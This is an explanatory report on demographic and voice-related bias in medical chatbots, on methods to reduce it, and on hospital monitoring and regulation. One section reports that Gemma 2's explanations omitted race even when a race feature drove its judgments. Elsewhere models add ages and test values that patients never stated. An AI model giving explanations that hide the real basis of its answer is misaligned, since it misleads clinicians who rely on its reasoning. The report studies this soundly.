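Doctors' views of AI are mixed. In the American Medical Association's survey, 76% of physicians thought AI could help with patient care, but about 40% were both excited and worried, according to Pain News Network's *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare*. Such attitudes reveal little about doctors' judgement, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that research on health professionals has mostly measured whether they accept AI and seldom whether they can evaluate it.

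The review recommends training clinicians to recognise invented facts, check performance by patient group and notice when a system is used on patients unlike those in its training data. It presents the benefit of this training as a hypothesis, and the evidence so far is not encouraging. In the trial described earlier, deliberate errors in a chatbot's answers misled physicians who had taken a course on AI. But the trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

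Even a well-trained doctor would miss some biases. The review describes an algorithm that chose patients for extra care but underestimated the needs of Black patients because it relied on predicted costs. A doctor who sees one patient's score at a time can hardly detect such a pattern, so besides training, clinicians need someone to collect results broken down by patient group.

Medical schools could test a course by randomly assigning students to take it now or later, then giving everyone cases that mix correct, wrong and biased advice. Counting only the errors students catch would be misleading. If the course cuts acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 40% but also cuts acceptance of correct advice from 90% to 70%, students have become more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart.

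## Reducing bias in a chatbot's answers

A hospital that finds bias in a chatbot can't assume that the next model will fix it. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5's decisions on 500 emergency cases varied across 32 identity labels at least as much as GPT-4o's had. The hospital can change the chatbot's instructions, edit patients' messages before they reach the model, supply guidelines or have a clinician check the answers. Training the model further or editing its weights directly requires access to those weights, which users of ChatGPT or Claude don't have.

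A remedy for bias can narrow the gap between two groups by improving results for the worse-served group or by making them worse for the better-served one. The second is called levelling down, and it helps nobody. If a chatbot is right for 80% of one group and 60% of another, raising the second figure to 70% halves the gap, but so does lowering the first to 70%.

### The same illness in three voices

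*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) tested eight ways to reduce bias on the same cases. The researchers took 1,000 patient cases from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and had a Gemini model retell each one in three voices. The clinical voice resembles a doctor's summary. In the socioeconomic voice, the patient talks about money and work. In the cultural voice, the patient talks about family and tradition and uses metaphors to describe bodily sensations. An automated check confirmed that the retellings kept every original fact, and three physicians who read 300 of them found no facts missing or altered.

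Twelve open models then answered the exam questions. Average accuracy was 63.5% in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% in the cultural voice. Accuracy in the two patient voices averaged 9.6 percentage points lower than in the clinical voice (range 8.2 to 11.0), which means 26% more wrong answers. All twelve models did worse with the patient voices, and the researchers found no sign that the drop was smaller for larger models.

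One patient had frontotemporal dementia, which affects behaviour and language. The clinical version of his case said that he denied hallucinations, and eight of eleven models diagnosed him correctly. In the cultural version he said "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and only two models were correct. Eight chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations. They seem to have treated his denial as a symptom.

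The retellings differ in more than voice, however. The clinical versions averaged 117 words, while the other two kinds averaged 261 and 301. Nearly all the clinical versions gave the patient's age as a number, compared with about half of the others. Most of the others also added something medically relevant, such as a home remedy. The others were written in the first person, and the researchers had set the Gemini model to choose words more randomly when writing them.

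Length, missing ages and added details don't seem to explain the whole loss of accuracy. In 84 of the socioeconomic retellings, the Gemini model pasted the complete original case at the end, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than in the clinical voice. In the 106 cases where both patient versions stated the age and added at most one relevant detail, the loss was 6.5 points (range 2.6 to 10.5). Isolating the effect of voice would also require neutral versions of the same length, written with the same randomness.

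The voices are artificial too. In the cultural version of the dementia case, the names of things "hide from my tongue like shy birds in a thicket", and few patients talk like that. The largest model had 24 billion parameters (internal numbers), probably far fewer than the leading commercial systems have. So the 9.6 points are good evidence that small models are sensitive to how someone tells a story, but they don't reliably show how much real patients lose.

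### Narrower gaps, worse answers

The table compares the eight remedies on the eleven models that could carry out all of them, so the accuracy gap starts at 9.8 points instead of 9.6. In the "form" methods, the model fills in fixed fields such as age, symptoms and test results, then answers from the form.

| Remedy | Clinical voice | Patient voices (average) | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
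| Reason step by step | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Instruction to ignore voice | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Instruction and step-by-step reasoning | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Rewrite the account first | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |
| Patient's account plus form | 62.6% | 56.1% | 6.5 |
| Form only | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Form and structured reasoning | 55.4% | 51.3% | 4.1 |
| Form, structured reasoning and tools | 53.5% | 49.5% | 4.0 |

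The instruction to ignore the patient's voice narrowed the accuracy gap between the clinical and patient voices by 14%, almost entirely because accuracy fell by 1.3 points in the clinical voice. Accuracy in the patient voices rose by only 0.1 points. The form halved the gap, but patients describing their own case got worse answers than with no remedy. The version with tools had the smallest gap but the lowest accuracy in both the clinical and patient voices, so a hospital that looked only at the gap would choose the least accurate system.

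Rewriting the account first also halved the accuracy gap between the patient and clinical voices, mainly by improving the answers to patients. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised accuracy in the patient voices just as much. It left a larger gap only because it raised accuracy in the clinical voice more than rewriting did. Singh and colleagues suggest combining the two methods but didn't test this.

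### Instructions in the prompt

An instruction is the easiest remedy to apply because it adds only a few sentences to each request. Singh and colleagues told the models to focus on objective facts and not to let the patient's language, health literacy or culture influence their reasoning. Combined with step-by-step reasoning, the instruction removed 22% of the gap. They tried only one wording, and another might work better.

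Step-by-step reasoning takes more time and computing power. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reasoning and agent-based systems often produce two to four times as much text, and a reply that used to be almost instant can take 5 to 10 seconds. This hardly matters to one patient with a question, but it does to a hospital processing thousands of messages.

Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, tested an added instruction on six leading models of late 2025. The instruction asked the model to consider whether irrelevant facts could have been different and to answer without them. They wrote one case about diagnosing epilepsy and one about treating it, each with a wealthy and a marginalised version of the patient. Each model answered every version ten times. The table shows how often each model diagnosed epilepsy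 correctly.

| Model | Wealthy patient, before | Marginalised patient, before | Wealthy patient, after | Marginalised patient, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% | 0% | 80% | 30% |
| Grok 4.1 | 60% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

On average, the accuracy gap between the wealthy and marginalised patients fell from 45 to 27 percentage points in diagnosis and from 25 to 8 in treatment. Average accuracy for the marginalised patient rose in both cases, so the gaps didn't narrow just because the models did worse for the wealthy patient. But much of the improvement came from Gemini 3 Pro. Without it, the gap would have fallen only from 40 to 32 points in diagnosis and from 16 to 12 in treatment. The instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.5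 worse at diagnosing the marginalised patient. In the treatment case, it narrowed that model's gap partly by lowering accuracy for the wealthy patient from 100% to 70%.

Two cases are too few to show how well the instruction works in general. The versions also differed in several ways. The wealthy patient in the diagnostic case was a male banker from Texas, and the other was an undocumented Mexican woman with dirty clothes. Nonepileptic seizures are more common in women, so part of the original gap may reflect her sex rather than her poverty.

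Other evidence that prompts can reduce bias may reflect only chance. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports ten significant differences by race or sex with a basic prompt, four with a prompt to repeat the diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results, and none with a prompt to reason step by step. The total of 14 is about what chance alone would produce in the study's 288 comparisons, which were not corrected for multiple testing, so there may have been no bias for the prompts to reduce.

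In the emergency-care experiment with 1.7 million answers, prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases, according to UCSF. That figure doesn't measure how much the differences shrank. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 studies published up to mid-2024. Seven of the studies tried to reduce bias, four of them with prompts, and six of the seven reported an improvement. The reviewers warn that studies with negative results are less likely to be published.

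An instruction meant to reduce bias can also reduce accuracy. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested prompts for conversations in which patients' thinking errors distort what they report. Telling the model to separate objective from subjective information raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's diagnostic accuracy by 2.0 points but lowered GPT-4o mini's by 7.0. Buyers therefore have to test the exact instruction and model they plan to use together.

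### Removing identity details

A developer can delete a patient's race from the prompt instead of telling the model to ignore it. Simple software can remove words such as "Black" or "homeless" before the message reaches the model. This costs little to run, but someone has to decide which details to remove for which questions.

Deleting the race label often leaves other clues in place. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) examined how Google's Gemma 2 processed hospital discharge summaries, only 4.3% of which mentioned race. In the larger version tested, one internal feature, or pattern of activity, responds to phrases such as "African American". Comparing the feature's strength in one summary about a Black patient and one about a White patient would identify which was which 72% of the time. The feature also responded to mentions of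 cocaine and incarceration.

Deleting details about a patient's identity can also remove facts that should affect the answer. If a question omits that a patient could be pregnant, the chatbot can't warn her about a CT scan. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, graders judged that 91% of pairs of questions that differed in the patient's identity should get the same answer. In the other 9%, the patient's identity may have been a good reason for a different answer.

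The form in Singh and colleagues' experiment left out much more than the patient's identity. They instructed the model to omit herbal teas, home remedies and any mention of delaying care because of cost. But some herbs interact with medicines (St John's wort weakens many of them), and a patient who can't afford a drug needs a cheaper one. In an automated check, the forms kept 80% of the facts from clinical versions but only 72% to 73% of those from patient versions. A developer could instead withhold social details when the model judges urgency and restore them when it plans treatment, but this needs testing too.

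### Rewriting the patient's message

In Singh and colleagues' most promising method, the model first rewrites the patient's story as a short clinical case in the third person. The researchers instruct it to keep every symptom, number, medicine and home remedy, to leave out money worries, emotions and metaphors, and to add nothing. A second request then gives the model the rewritten case and the question, but not the original story. The extra request adds cost and delay, although the researchers capped the rewrite at less than half the length they allowed for step-by-step reasoning.

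Rewriting significantly narrowed the gap in eight of eleven models. It corrected 56.8% of the answers that had been right in the clinical voice but wrong in a patient voice. In the dementia case, the number of models that reached the right diagnosis from the cultural version rose from two to eight. But rewriting also turned 19.8% of the correct answers to patient versions into wrong ones.

Part of the benefit of rewriting came from the experiment's design. After a rewrite, the model received the original exam question. Without a rewrite, it often had to find the question in the patient's own words. In the 207 cases where both patient versions contained the original question, rewriting reduced the gap by 3.3 points, compared with 5.6 in the others. Real patients' messages don't come with an exam question, so 3.3 points is probably the better estimate of the benefit in practice.

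The models also invented details despite the instruction to add nothing. In 34% of rewrites of patient versions, they gave a numerical age that the patient hadn't stated, typically about eight years off. They added a vital sign, test result or dose that wasn't in the story to 29% of rewrites from the socioeconomic voice and 19% from the cultural voice, compared with 8% from the clinical voice. The rate ranged from 5% for Gemma 3 12B to 39% for Ministral 8B. Rewrites kept 81% to 84% of the facts when the patient spoke in a marked voice, compared with 96% from the clinical voice.

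An invented blood pressure could do lasting harm if it entered a patient's record. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping the original story in front of the clinician and allowing the rewrite to state only values found in the original. A program can check for new numbers, and a chatbot that needs the patient's age can ask for it. The method requires a model that follows instructions well. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B, a model with extra medical training, usually failed to produce usable results, and its accuracy fell by 37.9 points.

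### Looking up guidelines

A chatbot can also search a library of approved guidelines and add the relevant passages to the prompt before it answers. In principle this should help with debunked claims, because a model given the current kidney formula doesn't have to rely on what it learned from older text. Someone has to keep the library up to date, and the added passages make every request longer.

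The closest test of guidelines is the version of Singh and colleagues' form with tools, which included normal ranges for laboratory tests, standard risk scores and facts about 47 drugs. The tools were used on about 47% of questions, and accuracy on those questions was 3.3 points lower than without them. This is weak evidence about guidelines because the tools contained no treatment recommendations and worked from forms that were already missing many facts.

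Looking up a guideline also can't correct a misunderstanding of the patient. In the dementia case, if a model misinterprets the man as seeing spirits, it will look up the wrong disease. Some official calculators still include race, so a chatbot could retrieve a racial adjustment and apply it.

### Further training on preferred answers

Developers can train a model to give the same answer whoever the patient is. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, did this with four small open models and about 1,500 medical questions. A stronger model, Gemini, acted as the teacher. For each question:

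1. The teacher answers a version that doesn't mention the patient's identity.
2. It adds a randomly chosen race, ethnicity or gender to the question.
3. The model in training answers this new version twice.
4. Software compares the meaning of both answers with the teacher's and marks the closer one as preferred.

Training then makes the preferred answer more probable than the rejected one by minimising this quantity:

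loss = −log σ(β × (*L*preferred − *L*rejected) − γ)

Here *L* is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to an answer, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, β sets the scale, and γ is the target margin between the preferred answer and the other one. The researchers adjusted only a small set of numbers added to the model, which takes less computing than adjusting the whole model.

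Before the fairness training, OpenBioLLM's probability of recommending a scan differed by more than 15 percentage points between demographic groups on six of ten questions, and by 35 points on one of them. The two models with extra medical training showed the most bias on almost all tasks, so medical training alone doesn't remove bias. After the fairness training, differences shrank in all four models on pain treatment, referrals and scans. In a third set of cases, which tested how far the model agreed with statements about a patient, the remaining differences were small enough to be due to chance.

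The method worked almost as well when each model acted as its own teacher. This suggests that the models mainly learned to answer as if the prompt hadn't mentioned identity, and needed little of the teacher's medical knowledge. Poulain and colleagues therefore warn developers to leave out questions where identity matters, such as those about pregnancy.

The published results don't rule out levelling down. The difference in pain treatment could have shrunk because the model now treats the worse-served group better, or because it refuses treatment to the better-served group more often. Accuracy on 500 questions about biomedical research didn't fall much, but those questions don't test whether patients got the right treatment. Developers should report accuracy for each group before and after training, as Singh and colleagues did for each voice.

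### Editing the inside of a model

Some researchers try to find the parts of a model that carry bias and change them directly. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) looked for neurons (small computing units inside the model) linked to race in three open models. They asked each model to guess a patient's race from a sentence in a clinical note that mentioned only a language or country. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Russian was the most common language among the White patients, so the model may have relied on a crude link between foreign languages and race.

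The researchers then reversed the effect of selected neurons while the models were answering. A moderate edit to neurons linked to explicit racial terms corrected all of Qwen 2.5 7B's wrong answers, about 80% of Llama's and 75% of Mistral 7B's. But Qwen had made only 36 errors and Mistral only 21. A stronger edit left Qwen without a usable answer 63% of the time. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether the edits made diagnoses or treatment fairer.

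Ahsan and Wallace tested switching off race-related features in Gemma 2 on medical tasks, with disappointing results. Switching off the feature linked to Black patients helped when the model invented patients, cutting the share of Black patients in cocaine cases from 88% to 46%. When the model had to judge a pain case or a patient's risk of a disease, switching off a set of race-related features left the racial difference unchanged in three of five tests and reduced it slightly in two. Instructing the model in one sentence not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five. In the fifth, on cocaine abuse, the instruction overcorrected and pushed the model towards suspecting abuse in White patients.

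Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic cases the model represents race together with medical concepts. If the same feature responds to both a patient's race and her high blood pressure in pregnancy, removing it may damage the model's medical judgement. For now, these methods are more useful for finding a hidden association than for removing it.

### Review by a person

A hospital can require a clinician to approve each answer before the patient sees it. If a clinic receives 500 messages a day and each check takes two minutes, the checks take almost 17 hours of clinicians' time a day. They are also unreliable, since clinicians in the crisis-line experiment tended to follow a biased model's recommendations.

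Reading the model's explanation may not help the reviewer detect bias. When Ahsan and Wallace strengthened the feature linked to Black patients, the share of patients whom Gemma 2 judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller version and 80 in the larger one. Race did not appear as a reason in any of the explanations. One explanation listed the patient's stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition, which a busy doctor could easily accept as reasons.

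Reviewers could spot bias more easily if they had answers to compare. Software could rerun each message with a different patient identity and, if the advice changed, alert the clinician and show her both answers. Each message would need several runs to separate bias from chance, which would multiply the computing required. A hospital could limit these checks to high-risk decisions, such as telling a patient with chest pain to stay at home.

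### Fixes that don't carry over

Reducing one kind of bias in a chatbot can leave another unchanged or make it worse. *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) tested prompting and further training on clinical cases and found that reducing gender bias could introduce ethnic bias, which a re-test for gender bias alone would miss.

How well these methods work also depends on the type of clue to a patient's background. Hu and colleagues' edits worked better on neurons linked to explicit racial terms than on those linked to languages and countries, where some of the original errors remained. Poulain and colleagues trained and tested their models with stated identities, so their results don't show whether the training helps a patient whose background is apparent only from a name or dialect. A model that has learned to ignore the word "Black" may also still react to the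 typos and changes of tone used in the earlier wording experiments.

Developers should set aside some identities, wordings and medical conditions when designing a remedy for bias, and use them only to test it. They also need to repeat the tests after further training. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) cites research on GPT-2 and Llama 2 in which the parts of the model responsible for bias shifted after such training, so an edit that worked on one version could miss those parts in the next.

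## Approving and monitoring a chatbot in a hospital or medical school

A fix for bias that works on one model can fail on the next, so a hospital has to keep checking a chatbot for as long as patients use it. This would apply, for example, to a chatbot that answers patients' messages at night and tells them whether to come in.

### From purchase to withdrawal

The hospital should first write down what the chatbot is for, in enough detail that clinicians can write test cases with correct answers. "Tells adults who message between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m. whether to call an ambulance, come in, wait until morning or stay at home" is specific enough, while "answers health questions" is too vague. The hospital should also list the groups it serves, including the languages they speak. If nobody has tested the chatbot in one of those languages, messages in it should go to a nurse, who must reply about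 as quickly as the chatbot would so that patients who speak that language don't get slower care.

Next, the hospital should ask the supplier for error rates by patient group, the number of cases behind them, and the model version and date. "No significant difference" means little unless the supplier also states how large a difference its test could have missed. US certification rules for health record software have given hospitals some of this information in a "model card", a summary of how an AI tool works and how its developer tested it. In December 2025 the government proposed dropping the requirement, according to Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*. Landi's *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026) reports that the final rule of October 2026 was much narrower than the proposal but kept most of its main aims. It is safer for the contract to require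 the information, along with advance notice of model changes, access to conversation logs and the right to run independent tests.

The hospital then has to test the system that patients will use, with the same model, instructions, guideline library and memory settings. A result for the same model elsewhere isn't enough, because two copies can behave differently, as they did in the pain audit. The hospital can first check whether the chatbot's answers change when the patient's identity is swapped or the message is reworded. After that, the chatbot can draft answers for a few weeks while nurses reply as usual and reviewers compare the drafts with the nurses' replies.

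Before seeing any results, the hospital should decide which ones would stop the launch. It needs a limit on wrong advice in every group as well as a limit on the gap between groups, because the gap can also narrow when advice gets worse for the better-served group. It should also decide what to do if the results are inconclusive, such as letting the chatbot handle only low-risk questions until there is enough evidence.

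Patients need a way to complain in their own language. Few will complain of bias, because they see only the answers the chatbot gives them. Staff should therefore treat any report of dangerous advice as possible bias and run an identity-swap test on the conversation before the next update.

Every update calls for a retest, including updates the hospital didn't request. A supplier often builds its product on another company's model, and that company may change the model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes this as one of the problems the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is trying to solve. The FDA has also asked how manufacturers, clinicians and hospitals should divide responsibility for monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that suppliers should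 make sure their products keep working well, but that in her experience this is "not always happening".

Finally, someone on duty must have the authority to switch the chatbot off at any hour, without waiting for a committee. Switching it off must also be practical. If the hospital has cut its night nurses because the chatbot handles the messages, the person in charge will hesitate to use that authority.

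### How many conversations to review

After the launch, clinicians can review a sample of real conversations and compare the share of wrong advice in each group. If the true shares are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of conversations needed from each group is about:

*n* = 2.80² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The factor 2.80 again corresponds to an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level. If the chatbot gives wrong advice to 10% of one group and 15% of another, the review needs 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 conversations per group. At five minutes each, reviewing all 1,360 would take about 113 hours.

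| Wrong advice in the first group | Wrong advice in the second group | Conversations to review per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 3,830 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 10% | 30% | 60 |

These figures assume that reviewers never make mistakes. If they overlook one wrong answer in five in both groups, the rates they record will be 8% and 12%, and they will need about 880 conversations per group. Reviewers should also not be told the patient's group when the text doesn't reveal it, because their expectations could create a gap between the recorded rates.

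Testing too often causes false alarms. If the hospital runs a fresh test at the 5% level every month, a perfectly fair chatbot has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. The hospital can plan fewer tests or use a stricter threshold for each. But staff should investigate a missed heart attack the same day, without waiting for a statistical result.

A difference in error rates between groups in real conversations may also reflect what each group asks rather than bias. If one group asks mostly about drug interactions and another mostly about colds, the first will probably get more wrong answers because its questions are harder. Reviewers should compare answers to similar questions, though this leaves fewer conversations for each comparison.

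### Small groups and missing records

If the chatbot has 2,000 conversations a month and a group accounts for 3% of them, the hospital will need more than 11 months to collect 680 conversations from that group. If the true error rate is 15% for that group and 10% for the comparison group, the chatbot will by then have given the group about 34 more wrong answers than it would have at 10%.

Reviewing every conversation from the small group, and extra ones from the large group, shortens the wait. With 2,000 conversations from the large group, the hospital needs about 470 from the small one, which take just under eight months to collect. Hospitals that use the same version of the chatbot could also pool their results. If a group has only a few conversations a month, most of the evidence will have to come from repeated tests on written cases, even though these don't fully reproduce how real patients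 write.

Missing data on race can hide a gap between groups altogether. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 Black patients, 700 have their race on file and get wrong advice 10% of the time. The other 300 have no race on file, perhaps because they rarely see a doctor, and get wrong advice 25% of the time. The true rate for all 1,000 is 14.5%, but the monitoring report will show 10%.

The hospital should report results for patients of unknown race separately, since a high error rate among them is a warning sign. It can also invite patients to state their race and preferred language, explain why it is asking, and store the answers where the chatbot can't read them. Missing language data is easier to fill in because software can usually detect the language from a patient's messages. But the software will wrongly record a preference for English when patients write in simple English because they think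 the chatbot requires it.

### US civil rights law

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A federal rule, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024), applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which it defines as any tools that a covered organisation uses to support clinical decisions. The overnight chatbot would almost certainly count. A hospital must make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure a protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. The rule doesn't set a sample size or an acceptable gap, so a record of the steps above would help show that the hospital made reasonable efforts.

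The duties on decision tools have applied since May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025). They apply to any provider that takes payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people (DLA Piper, 2024). They generally don't cover a general-purpose chatbot that patients use at home, because the rule applies to organisations that receive federal health funding, not to technology companies as such. A hospital that offers the same model on its own website is responsible for how it uses the model.

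Even in a hospital, the rule doesn't cover some of the biases that researchers have found. Housing and income aren't protected characteristics, although they produced some of the strongest effects in the audits. The duty to identify risky tools clearly covers a chatbot that reads a race field in the patient's record, but it is much less clear whether it covers one that responds to dialect or typing errors. A federal court struck down the rule's gender identity provisions in October 2025. The US Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces the rule, said in June 2026 that it could no longer enforce those provisions. It said it would still enforce the protections against discrimination based on race, national origin, age and disability, and against other forms of sex discrimination.

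A further change in July 2026 made unintended racial bias harder to challenge. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS's regulations had also prohibited practices with a discriminatory effect, even if unintentional, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains. HHS has now limited enforcement under Title VI to intentional discrimination, though it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. The change didn't repeal the rule on decision tools. But a Title VI complaint would probably fail if a chatbot gave worse advice to people who write in a dialect and nobody had intended it. A hospital that had measured the gap and ignored it might have a weaker defence.

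### The FDA and home chatbots

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Some software for clinicians is exempt. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the exemption covers only software that advises health professionals and lets them independently check the basis of its recommendations. It doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients.

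General-purpose chatbots remain outside FDA oversight even when patients use them for health, according to MedTech Dive. Their makers state a different purpose; OpenAI, for example, says ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". An HHS spokesperson told MedTech Dive in 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. However, McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* reports that the FDA has cleared software from the company UpDoc that uses an LLM to talk to patients. The two accounts may differ over which part of UpDoc's product is the regulated device.

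The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. It discusses testing a chatbot's competence somewhat as doctors are tested, with benchmarks first and then confirmation in clinical use. One reason is that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for ordinary software testing, according to a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither guidance nor a change of policy.

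### State, European and international rules

Since January 2025, California has required hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to label AI-written messages about a patient's clinical information and explain how to reach a person. The requirement doesn't apply if a licensed professional has reviewed the message, and it doesn't cover chatbots that patients use independently. A second California law, in force since January 2026, forbids AI developers from implying that their system holds a healthcare licence, but neither law requires a test for bias.

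State law is changing quickly. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) counts more than 200 AI statutes in 48 states, mostly on transparency, consumer protection and child safety. It also notes that a December 2025 executive order authorised the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so some of these laws may be struck down.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, including emergency triage systems and AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. These requirements include risk management, checks on training data and human oversight. They were originally due to apply to triage systems from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a hospital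 should confirm the dates in force before it signs a contract. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on what the supplier says it is for, so the requirements usually don't apply to a general-purpose chatbot used at home. Its developer still has separate duties, such as documenting the underlying model.

The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can handle images and other data as well as text, covers patients' own use of chatbots. It recommends independent audits after release, with published results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability. The guidance isn't binding on companies or governments.

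### Medical schools

A medical school can follow the same steps with different measurements. It can count the patients that a case generator invents, and compare a grading tool's marks with blind human marking.

By monitoring real marks in a single year group of 150 with 12 Black students, a school could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.84 standard deviations or more, enough to move an average student down to the 20th percentile. The school can detect much smaller effects by re-scoring the same work under different names. Until it has done that, a teacher should confirm any mark that counts towards a student's progress.

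The general standards of the Liaison Committee on Medical Education, which accredits medical schools in the United States, are relevant to these tools. They require schools to monitor the content of the curriculum and to follow a fair and formal process before any action that may affect a student's status. A school would struggle to call a process fair if neither the student nor the teacher could find out why software gave a failing mark. The Association of American Medical Colleges' 2025 principles for AI in medical education are more detailed, but they are not conditions of accreditation. They advise schools to keep people in charge, disclose the use of AI, give students equal access to it, protect their data, and monitor and evaluate the tools.

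Section 1557, a US civil rights law, also applies to medical schools with federal health funding because it covers health education for professionals. HHS (2026) relied on it, together with Title VI, when it found violations in admissions at Duke University's medical school, a case that didn't involve AI. Section 1557's specific duties on decision tools probably don't cover a chatbot that only writes practice cases, since it doesn't support decisions about real patients. In Europe, the AI Act lists systems that evaluate students' learning as high-risk, so a grading chatbot may face stricter rules than one that answers patients' questions at home.

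### Would stricter duties help?

The Petrie-Flom Center article argues that the FDA should already treat ChatGPT Health as a medical device. The FDA can infer a product's intended use from its design and from how customers use it, not just from the maker's disclaimer. People will foreseeably ask ChatGPT Health to explain a cough or a skin blemish, and the article treats the lack of safeguards against this as evidence of its intended use. That inference is disputable, because a search engine doesn't stop people from diagnosing themselves either. The article's stronger argument is that ChatGPT Health tailors its answers to a user's own records, which makes them look like personal medical advice. It also argues that poorer users have the strongest financial reason to believe a chatbot that wrongly tells them nothing is wrong.

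There is also a case for restoring liability for unintended effects. Writing about a similar Justice Department rule, the National Health Law Program argues in *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* that such liability lets communities challenge practices that look neutral but cause harm. Most chatbot bias would fit that description, since developers rarely intend it. HHS replies that the old provisions encouraged organisations to make decisions by race to improve their statistics. With chatbots, this could mean making advice worse for better-served groups, or adjusting advice by race until the averages match. A duty to reduce wrong advice in each group would give hospitals less reason to do either.

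Opponents of stricter rules point to the harm delay can do. Free the People's *Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA* argues that companies limit their chatbots to wellness advice because making them better at diagnosis would subject them to device regulation. To support this, the advocacy group claims that AI consistently outperforms most doctors at diagnosis, but the British experiment showed that strong results on written cases don't guarantee good results with the public. Still, if a chatbot would get 30 more patients a month to hospital in time, a three-month review would mean 90 patients don't get there in time.

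Unclear rules can also cause delay. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that many companies are sticking to administrative tools until the FDA explains what it will require, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

One compromise is to let products reach patients sooner and monitor them more closely afterwards. According to Covington (2026), the FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product's release in exchange for strong monitoring. This would put most of the risk from bias on small groups. A hospital might notice within weeks a problem that affects half its patients, but need most of a year to detect the same problem in a group that makes up 3% of them. Identity-swap tests and tests in each language avoid this weakness because testers can write as many cases for a small group as for a large one. These tests also take little enough effort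 that they could be required before release without much delay, though clinicians need time to write and check the cases.
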